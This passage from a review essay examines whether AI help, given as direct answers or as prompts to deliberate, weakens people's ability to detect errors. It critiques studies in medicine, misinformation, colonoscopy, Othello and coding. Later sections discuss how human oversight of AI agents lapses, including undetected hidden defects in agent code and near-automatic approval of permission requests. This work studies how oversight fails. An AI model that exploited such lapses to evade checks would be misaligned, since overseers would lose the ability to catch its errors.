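| Choice of the AI's favoured category on new, evenly split samples | 76% | 39% |
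| Errors on the other samples | about 0% | about 2% |

The evidence was visible in every sample, and students who had worked alone almost never misread it. Students who had used the AI repeated its mistake about a quarter of the time, and they also made the mistake on evenly split samples that the AI had never classified for them. On the samples where the AI had given good advice, they did slightly better than the students who had worked alone.

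Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could account for all of this. If students had moved their dividing line between positive and negative samples towards the AI's, they would misclassify samples near the line and do well on the rest. They could probably still see which samples were darker. On this reading, they had learned the wrong rule but still saw well and worked carefully.

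The published tests treated each classification as independent, although every student made many, so they overstate the certainty of the result. But the difference between 26% and 1% is large enough that correcting for this would probably not remove it.

Learning a false rule from an assistant could weaken a person's vigilance even if they check later claims carefully. Suppose an assistant has repeatedly told the man with the blood-pressure tablets that herbal products do not interact with medicines. When another assistant says that his supplement is safe, he may carefully check the claim against what he knows and accept it. A warning would help him only if it stopped him from learning the rule or prompted him to look for evidence outside his own memory.

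Early warnings seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments on the same kind of task, in which people worked first with an AI that made a systematic error and then without AI. People who had been warned carried less of the error into the unaided phase. This agrees with Verification Learning Theory's prediction that doubt about an assistant can protect later judgment, though the theory concerns practice in which people also read a correct explanation after every case.

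Pupils in Turkey apparently did not pick up faulty reasoning from their chatbot, GPT Base. They did not do reliably worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems on which it tended to reason badly. A plausible explanation is that the simulated AI made the same simple mistake every time, which people could learn, whereas GPT Base made different mistakes on different problems and pupils copied them without much thought. If this is right, the most dangerous assistant for later judgment is one that is nearly always right and makes consistent errors.

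The experiment with medical students compared AI assistance only with no AI, so it does not show whether another format would have protected them. A question such as "Which colour is more common?" would have drawn attention to the contradiction between the cells and the label. But an assistant with the same bias could also have taught the wrong rule by asking leading questions.

### When every correct answer is "positive"

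Another experiment on medical students, by Cabitza and Vicente, did compare several kinds of AI support. In it, 289 students completed a simulated diagnostic task, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 221 who had help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's advice, a second also saw its confidence level, and a third learned after each case whether their answer and the AI's were correct.

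All three formats gave a verdict, so the experiment compares ways of giving direct answers rather than comparing direct answers to support for deliberation. One of the formats let students discover the AI's mistakes.

Afterwards, students diagnosed 70 cases without AI. Forty depended on criteria they knew, and 30 on a hidden criterion. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| | Advice | Advice and confidence | Feedback on each case |
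|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases, hidden criterion | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| 40 cases, known criteria | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Students who had received feedback scored highest on the hidden criterion, by about 8 and 10 points, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Cabitza and Vicente take this as a sign that feedback helped students learn the criterion.

However, the correct diagnosis in all 30 of those cases was "positive", so a student who had learned nothing but had become more inclined to say "positive" would also have scored higher. This is the problem, described earlier, of a test that records catches but not false alarms.

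Students who had received feedback diagnosed about 2.3 more of the hidden-criterion cases correctly than students who had seen only advice, but about 1.6 fewer of the known-criteria cases, for a net gain of less than one case out of 70. A general shift towards answering "positive" would produce this pattern if the additional known-criteria cases they got wrong were mostly negative. Partial learning could also produce it, if students applied the new criterion to cases where it did not belong.

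Because the data are public, researchers could check how often each group called a negative case positive. If that rate was the same in all groups, feedback probably taught students something. If it rose with their score on the hidden criterion, students may only have become more willing to call a case positive.

The way students were assigned to groups adds a smaller uncertainty. Cabitza and Vicente assigned them by birth month, which probably has little to do with diagnostic ability. But this method produced groups of uneven size (57 students had feedback and 94 had advice with confidence), and it protects less than random assignment against existing differences between the groups.

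### Minutes later

Most of these tests came within minutes of the AI's last help, too soon to separate lost skill from a passing mood. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose the assistant or because working alone briefly felt slow, and they might have recovered by the next day. Small differences could equally grow when people use AI daily. The pupils in Turkey had four sessions, but each exam came straight after practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about durable learning. Dolan (2026) also notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the experiment covered one subject in one school when chatbots were still a novelty.

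*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) tested people after a longer delay. Thirty adults did puzzles, reading exercises and similar tasks twice a week for four weeks, half of them with ChatGPT. In the week after the tasks ended, both groups repeated parts of a standard intelligence test, and the study found no difference in how much they had improved. With 15 people in each group, it would probably have detected only a very large difference. The test also covered vocabulary and mental arithmetic, which are stable in adults, and a few hours of puzzles might not change them with or without AI.

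People may be able to learn from finished answers under the right conditions. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI suggested replies during live conversations. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their productivity gains. Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain the contrast with the pupils in Turkey, because an agent who adapts a suggested reply immediately sees how the customer reacts, while a pupil who copies a solution gets no such response. Nobody randomised that difference, and the study again measured productivity rather than error detection, but it is evidence against the view that every ready-made answer reduces skill.

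The table sets out which formats each experiment compared and what the later test measured. All the later tests took place without AI.

| Study | Formats compared | How people got their format | Delay before the test | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Answers, hints or textbook | At random, by class | Minutes | Mathematics skill | Hints 5 points above answers, not detectable with small-sample methods |
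| Liu and colleagues, main comparison | AI or no AI | At random | None | Fractions and reading skill | 6 to 17 points lower after AI |
| Liu and colleagues, within the AI group | Answers or hints | Own choice | None | Fraction skill | 11 points lower after answers, possibly through selection |
| Asher and colleagues | Correct answer, explanations or questions, all after an attempt | At random | Minutes | Skill at writing equations | Questions 9 points above explanations on practised material, no detected gain elsewhere |
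| *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* | Recommendation with explanation, the same after a first choice, or explanation alone | Separate experiments | Same session | Learning | Learning only from explanation alone |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or no AI | At random | Minutes | Understanding of code, including debugging | 17 points lower after AI, with the widest gap in debugging |
| Vicente and colleagues | Direct verdicts or no AI | Assigned to AI or no AI | Next phase | Classification, including cases the AI had got wrong | 26% errors on those cases after AI, 1% without |
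| Cabitza and Vicente | Advice, advice with confidence, or advice with feedback | By birth month | Next phase | Diagnosis, with all hidden-criterion cases positive | Feedback 8 to 10 points higher on those cases, similar overall |
| Benítez and colleagues | AI or no AI | At random | Up to a week | General cognitive ability | No difference detected |

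## Studies that follow people over weeks

If direct answers weaken people's ability to notice errors, the loss should still be present when they work on another day. In the main attempt to track error detection over several weeks, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 adults in the United States and Britain judge news items in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4.

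In each session, people first saw four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated with AI, and judged each one real or fake. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

The chatbot was instructed to persuade people of the correct judgment, with the help of a web search. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right kept their answer in 99%. Everyone committed to an answer before the chatbot argued for its own, so the format was technically judge-first, but the conversation was mostly closer to a direct answer than to a round of questions.

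People were about 21 points more accurate on average when they had the chatbot's help. Their unaided accuracy on new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0.

The loss came almost entirely from fakes. Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, or roughly 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points every two weeks, which could be chance. People seem to have become worse at telling fakes from real items, unless the later fakes were harder. If they had only become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real items.

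### Why this is not yet a lasting decline

The experiment had no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI or used a chatbot with a different style. Trattner also points out that without such a comparison, it is hard to blame the AI. People who do the same paid task for the third time may simply care less about it.

Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so these losses alone cannot have caused the decline. But they make it uncertain whether less patient people would show the same pattern.

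The small number of items is a bigger problem. The degrees of freedom in the main test imply about 660 judgments, or roughly three per person per session, so a typical person judged fewer than two fakes at the end of each session. The study used 49 items in total, so a few difficult fakes in the last session could have lowered the scores. The paper also reports 1,512 ratings for each phase, which is more than 67 people could have made in three sessions of this length. The data are public, so researchers can check both points.

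Accuracy at the start of sessions is the best reason to doubt a lasting loss. Compared with week 0, it was slightly higher at week 2 and 6.8 points lower at week 4, though the drop could be due to chance. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done worse at the start of a session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that tiredness or short-lived dependence on the chatbot contributed to the decline, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

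Tiredness is a plausible explanation, since the final test came near the end of a 40-minute session. But the first session was just as long, so people would have had to tire faster each time. Short-lived dependence could grow over time if people relaxed more after each session with a chatbot that was always right.

The evidence for recovery is also weak. The margin of error for the change in accuracy at the start of sessions runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 15.3, so accuracy could have fallen as much at the start as at the end. The estimated declines per two weeks were 3.5 points at the start of sessions and 7.7 at the end, each with a standard error of 2.2. If the true declines were equal, there would be about an 18% chance of a gap that large, by a rough calculation.

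Scores at the start of sessions may also reflect lower effort. People knew the chatbot would discuss each item with them a moment later, so they had less reason to think hard about their first answers than about those at the end of the session, when they expected no further help.

The study also doesn't show whether people would have caught the chatbot's own mistakes. Before the study began, the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged, so agreeing with it was a good strategy. People agreed with it more as the month went on. Phrases of agreement rose from 21% to 29% on the researchers' keyword measure, though the keywords included "yes" and "okay", which people also say to be polite.

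### Guiding questions and early answers

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational tactics associated with better detection. They had an AI model label each conversation for 21 tactics, such as asking guiding questions or giving the answer at the start. They then correlated the tactics with people's accuracy on fakes before, during and after the chatbot's help.

Guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection afterwards (r = 0.29). While the chatbot was present, they correlated with slightly worse detection (r = −0.18), though this could be due to chance. Questions that slow people down but teach them something would produce this pattern. Giving the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy before help (r = −0.31). *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, MIT Media Lab's summary for the public, concludes that how people use AI matters more than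 whether they use it.

The correlations do not support such a firm conclusion. Guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before help (r = 0.46) than after it. Some of those earlier judgments came from the first session, before anyone had used the chatbot, so its questions cannot have improved them. More likely, the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. It was instructed to change wrong judgments, so people who were often wrong would have received more facts and gotten answers sooner. That alone could explain why early answers correlated with low accuracy.

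Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. With 21 tactics and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 correlations, and about three would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if no tactic had any effect. The published percentages imply that each correlation is based on 48 cases, although 67 people finished the study. With 48 cases, the true correlation for guiding questions could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.53. The largest correlation in the paper, −0.56 between playing devil's advocate and accuracy while people had the chatbot's help, depends on six cases in which the chatbot used that tactic.

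One of the stronger results goes against the idea that deliberation helps. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, a question meant to make them reflect, they did worse alone afterwards (r = −0.42, p = 0.003). Rani and colleagues suggest that repeated challenges weaken people's trust in their own judgment, but the chatbot may also have asked people this more often if they already sounded unsure.

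The chatbot's style also changed during the study. On the keyword measure, its questions to people fell from 36% in the first session to about 25% in the second and stayed near that level. The later sessions were therefore closer to direct answers than the first, but the study did not randomly assign this change.

### Two formats, tested a week later

Two recent experiments randomly assigned people to formats and tested them on new claims after a week or more. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a fact-checking assistant. One guided people through sources, arguments and earlier fact-checks, and asked for a provisional judgment after each step. The other gave a verdict with supporting sources. The researchers assigned 640 American adults to one of these versions or to a control group that read unrelated news.

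About 70% of them returned ten days later and, without the assistant, judged some claims from the first session and some new ones. A separate group of 321 people had checked the first session's claims with their own searches.

| Share of claims judged correctly | Right after the task | Old claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration | 84% | 58% | 59% |
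| Verdict with sources | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |
| Own search (recruited separately) | 73% | – | 77% |

The verdict and guided exploration both helped greatly at first, but neither left people detectably better at judging new claims than the group that had read unrelated news. The verdict did about 2 points better than guided exploration. Judging from the published test, the data are compatible with guided exploration being up to about 6 points better or 10 points worse.

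The versions may have been more alike than their names suggest. People who received a verdict still used 3.1 of the five checking strategies on average, compared with 4.0 in the guided version. The paper also says in one place that the guided version withheld the verdict and in another that it gave one after the evidence. If it did give one, the study compared an immediate answer with a delayed one.

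Churina and colleagues report that people in the guided version kept their checking habits even though their accuracy did not last. But they measured this by the size of the change in strategy use, regardless of its direction, so the measure does not distinguish habits that people kept from habits they dropped.

The people who searched for themselves did best by far, but the researchers did not assign them at random alongside the others, and only 46% returned for the second session. A 16-point gain in accuracy on new claims seems very large for a single session of searching, so perhaps the people who came back were more capable or more interested. The instructions also let them use any tool in the first session, so some may have used a chatbot.

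The other experiment, which Trattner summarises in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, used health claims like the one about fasting and blood-pressure tablets. Researchers assigned 552 American adults to practise on ten claims in one of three ways. The answer-first group saw the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim. The evidence-first group saw evidence and made a judgment before seeing the verdict. The third group practised with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims, with evidence available but no AI answer.

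People who had practised with evidence first did slightly worse than the answer-first group, with 0.79 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 0.62 to 1.002). If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time. Chance could explain the gap (p = 0.052), but the interval nearly rules out the evidence-first advantage we would expect if direct answers did more harm.

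The formats differed in whether the AI's verdict came before or after people's own judgment, but also in people's opportunities to revise their answers and their exposure to feedback. Any of these differences could have affected later accuracy. The AI was always correct, so people in the answer-first group received reliable explanations and never had to notice an error. A format that asks people to think first might show a benefit only when the assistant is sometimes wrong.

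Both experiments report overall accuracy without separate rates for errors caught and false alarms. Both also gave people only a single session of practice, so they are poor tests of what happens after months of use. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to direct answers or help that supports deliberation, then tested their error detection repeatedly over several weeks.

### One corrected belief, two months later

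A longer follow-up shows how much people can change without any relevant help. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person rated 16 such myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss the myth they believed most strongly with an AI, read a textbook-style passage about it, or chat with an AI about something unrelated.

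The table shows average belief in the chosen myth among people who completed every session.

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The AI dialogue had the largest effect at first. Corbett and Tangen concluded that its advantage over the textbook had faded by two months, because the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with everyone included and found that the gap had shrunk only slightly, from 9.8 points straight after the session to 8.2 points two months later.

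The dialogue's lead over unrelated chat shrank from 36.6 points to 20.8. About three-fifths of the decrease came from the unrelated-chat group, whose belief fell by nearly 10 points after the session although nobody had corrected them. Regression to the mean may be part of the reason, because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time. Uneven dropout could also have contributed, since 20% of the unrelated-chat group had left by two months, compared with 12% of the dialogue group and 8% of the textbook group.

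Belief in the unrelated-chat group fell by about 14 points between the first and last ratings, nearly as much as unaided accuracy fell in Rani and colleagues' experiment. Belief and accuracy are different measures, but a comparison group can evidently change by that much for reasons unrelated to the help being studied. In *Althea*, the group that read unrelated news also became 9 points less accurate on the old claims within ten days, without having used the assistant.

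Correcting one myth did not make people detectably more sceptical of the other 15. This is some evidence that being argued out of a mistake does not make people more vigilant in general, although the researchers measured belief and did not ask anyone to find errors. Every statement in the survey was a myth, so the researchers could not measure how often people wrongly doubted true ones. Both the dialogue and the passage supplied the correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people work out the answer themselves.

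### Four months of essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known long study of AI use, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in sessions spread over four months. It did not measure error detection either. For three sessions, 18 people used an AI chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which chatbot users wrote without help and people who had worked without tools used the chatbot.

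The researchers reported that chatbot users had weaker connectivity between brain regions, were less able to quote from their essays, and felt less ownership of them. These differences did not fully disappear when chatbot users went back to writing alone, so the researchers described an accumulating "cognitive debt". Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

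Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the usual 80%, but the 18 people in the final session would be too few by any ordinary standard. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about that session. In its results section, former chatbot users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to the chatbot, but in its discussion they quoted them less accurately.

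Another weakness of the fourth session is that people wrote on topics they had already written about. Nobody repeated a topic with the same tool, so researchers cannot separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of familiarity with the topic. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

The paper goes too far when it treats the lack of a detectable difference in quoting between the search-engine group and the group without tools as evidence of no effect. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

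People understandably have trouble quoting an essay they did not fully write. But this trouble suggests one way vigilance could suffer, because people who barely remember a text are unlikely to notice later that something in it is wrong. Kosmyna and colleagues did not test this. They compared the chatbot with other tools and with no tools, but not with a chatbot that asks questions.

### Whether forcing wears off

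Cognitive forcing designs, such as judge-first, could lose their effect as people get used to them. People may think carefully about their own answer the first few times but type anything by the hundredth. Researchers call this kind of change a habituation effect, meaning a difference between people's assisted decisions on first use and those after repeated use.

No study appears to have tested whether this happens with forcing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, the evidence for forcing comes from single-shot decision tasks. The meal experiment described earlier gave people only 13 questions with each design. Forcing can also fail before people have had time to get used to it. In an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from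 AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy thinking less than others do.

Rani and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a repeated test, because over a month people had to judge 12 items before discussing them with a chatbot. Their scores improved from the first answer to the second by 22 points at week 0, 15 at week 2 and 26 at week 4, with no steady trend. But the chatbot was always right, so a person who had stopped thinking would have gained at least as much from its help as one who was still thinking hard. A decline in vigilance would show up in how often people catch wrong advice, which this experiment could not measure.

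The benefit could also grow with practice if making a judgment each time helped people learn where the assistant tends to go wrong. To tell whether the benefit grows or fades, researchers would need to compare people who had used the same format for different lengths of time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about study designs for such questions. If people start typing guesses to get past the screen, their first answers will become quicker and less accurate than those of people who work alone on the same items, which could be an early sign of fading.

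## Observation of people using AI in practice

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

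Late in 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

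Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The tool gives a direct answer by pointing at the growth. Nobody tested a version that left more to the doctor, such as one that showed its marks only after the doctor had inspected a stretch of bowel. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study could not show whether another format would have prevented it.

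The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the doctors missed adenomas, because nobody knows how many of the patients had them. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would fall even if the doctors were just as careful as before.

### A busier winter

The patients changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the tool arrived. The centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or rushed.

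The later patients were also younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were male, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the analysis could not fully adjust for it. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

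The results on days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the 28.4% from before they had the tool. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with AI should have stayed level or gone up. Something seems to have lowered detection on all days, though the drop on AI days is small enough to be chance. The cause could be different patients, tiredness, or doctors paying less attention whether or not the tool was on.

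Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that people who expect support become less motivated and less focused. This is more plausible than lost practice, because the doctors did almost as many examinations without AI after the tool arrived as before. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a real skill in three months.

The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% could be chance. By a rough calculation, the women account for two-thirds of the drop in detections. The highest scorers may have fallen furthest because they were lucky in the first period, but that luck alone would not lower the average.

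### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

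| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The apparent lasting gain among less experienced doctors disappears once the analysis accounts for which of them did the examinations. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool did not help these doctors while they had it. Perhaps they mostly ignored it, in which case removing it would have changed little.

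Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the tool's marks might fade soon after the tool is gone.

A third study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. The design implies that doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did. Yet doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a small loss, and the study did not assign patients at random. Still, two studies that found no decline,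 and the upheaval in Poland that winter, suggest that a good part of the Polish decline had causes other than AI.

Skill loss is more plausible when people stop doing a task altogether for years. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer practise, but it concerns the ability to do the work rather than to notice errors in it.

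### Asking for moves in Othello

None of these studies compared different kinds of AI help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, mentioned earlier, did compare them in an online study, but the kind of help participants got depended largely on their own messages.

In the larger part of *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, 111 adults finished a game of Othello with an AI coach, then played two similar endings alone. The researchers gave the coach the best next move, which it could reveal on request. It named the best move in 41% of its replies and described the position in 39%, and some replies did both.

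In the study, people's explaining their own thinking was correlated with better unaided play later (+0.36), and their asking for the move was correlated with worse play (−0.22). The results for the AI's replies are less firm. Naming the move was correlated with worse unaided play later (−0.24) and describing the position with better play (+0.23), but these correlations come from unplanned tests of five kinds of reply, so neither would clearly meet a stricter threshold.

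People's ability may have affected the kind of help they got, rather than the naming of moves making them worse. Someone who sees that White threatens a corner can discuss the position with the coach, while someone who sees nothing asks what to do and gets a move. The first person would probably have played better alone than the second even if neither had used the coach.

The coach's replies depended heavily on the message. When a message asked for a solution, the odds that the coach would name a move were about 13 times as high. The researchers also rewrote real messages, replayed them to four AI models, and found that the wording itself changed the reply. This test could not show whether the reply changed anyone's later play.

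The researchers tried to rule out differences in ability by adjusting for people's first move, made before the coach was available, their confidence in that move, and their self-rated skill. The link between explaining and later play remained intact. However, these measures barely predicted how well people played even in a group that never had a coach. They were therefore poor measures of ability, and adjusting for them does little to rule out differences in it.

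That group's 100 members played about as well on the last two endings as people who had used the coach. The only coached players who differed reliably from the group were those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages, and they finished 1.78 discs per game ahead of it. People who often asked for moves were not reliably behind the group. If any of this is causal, it looks more like a benefit from thinking aloud than harm from direct answers.

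All of it concerns skill at Othello. The coach had the right move every time, so the players had no false advice to catch.

### Checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents, with a focus on errors. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students. The participants said they checked carefully when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had done well so far. One described deciding that the AI was doing a good job: "Okay, I can offload this."

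This is roughly what is recommended under Lijo's model of checking, as long as the person's estimate of the error rate is right. Some interviewees knew they were skipping checks, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had skipped them. A visible failure could lead people to resume checking, as it did for one user after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

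The researchers then tested these accounts with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made it fail the supplied tests, and one that passed them despite a hidden defect. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct program.

People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 65 cases they did more than the required tests, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not see what it meant. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

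One task required the program to subtract refunds from a member's bill, but the agent's version ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants needed some idea of what might be wrong as well as a willingness to check, so their skill in Python mattered. Those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones.

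A visible failure may restore checking less well than it first appears to. In the experiment, people fixed 50% of hidden defects (12 of 24) that came straight after a visible one, but 9% (1 of 11) when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that renewed scrutiny may fade after a single success, but note that the second group had only six people.

People fixed about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure. If failure raised checking only temporarily, we would expect the rate to fall back to around 39%. The drop to 9% suggests that those six people were unusually weak or unlucky. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. Overall, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

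People fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their first three programs had performed. They didn't check more often, but they recognised the defect in more cases. Everyone had both feedback and practice, so either could explain the improvement.

The study also offers weak evidence on whether long use of direct answers reduces vigilance. People with more experience of AI agents fixed about as many hidden defects as others. However, with only 36 people and self-reported experience, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. Experienced users may also have been better checkers to begin with, which could have hidden a decline.

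### Usage data from Anthropic

AI companies can observe far more people than any laboratory can. Anthropic has published several figures about its assistant, Claude, and its programming agent, Claude Code. The company chose what to measure and release, and it sells both products.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Interruptions were therefore more common among experienced users, although complacency should make people intervene less as they gain experience. But experienced users also let Claude Code act without approval more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grew with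 use.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something needs correcting. That is a sensible way to supervise a fairly reliable agent. However, people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions differ from those who give up, and they may set it larger tasks that give them more reasons to interrupt. They may also interrupt to add an instruction they forgot, not to correct a mistake.

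Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users who see permission requests approve 97% of them. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because most requests are probably safe. If three in every hundred commands were harmful, a user could reach 97% by rejecting only those three, or by approving them and rejecting three harmless ones. Measuring how often users reject harmful commands and how often they reject harmless ones would distinguish these cases.

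Anthropic used the figure to support making "auto mode", which lets the agent work longer without interruption, the default on several plans. It reported that business customers who used the mode completed about 25% more code changes. Someone mainly concerned with vigilance might have used the earlier figure to argue for fewer requests, each requiring more thought.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* also examined whether people question finished work. It compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", a finished output such as a document or a program, with 8,621 in which it did not. When Claude produced an artifact, users were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). They were more likely to clarify their goals beforehand, by 14.7 points according to Anthropic's *A discussion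 guide for the AI Fluency Index*.

Polished work may look as though it needs no checking, which would count against direct answers. But Anthropic acknowledges that the data are correlational, and people who ask for a finished program have different aims from people who ask for an explanation. Users can also test a program or read a document closely outside the conversation, where Anthropic would have no record of it.

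### Choosing to do some of the thinking

Experiments usually assign a format, but most people who use a chatbot can choose how it helps them. Axios' *Finish Line* (2026), reporting on the fluency index, notes that users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. That figure covers every kind of preference, so explicit requests for hints or questions must be rarer. It does not measure the use of learning modes, since someone who had picked one from a menu might not need to ask.

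In the Othello experiment, people could ask for any kind of help, and they sought a mixture. About 28% of their messages asked for a solution, and 31% explained their own thinking. But these people were paid volunteers who had passed a test of writing AI prompts, and they had to send at least five messages. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, which had no minimum number of messages, people who mainly sought answers outnumbered those who mainly sought hints by more than two to one.

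Even people who explain their thinking often want to be told whether it is right. In Othello, players often named a move and asked the coach whether it was good, in effect choosing a judge-first format. The coach tended to reply by naming the best move.

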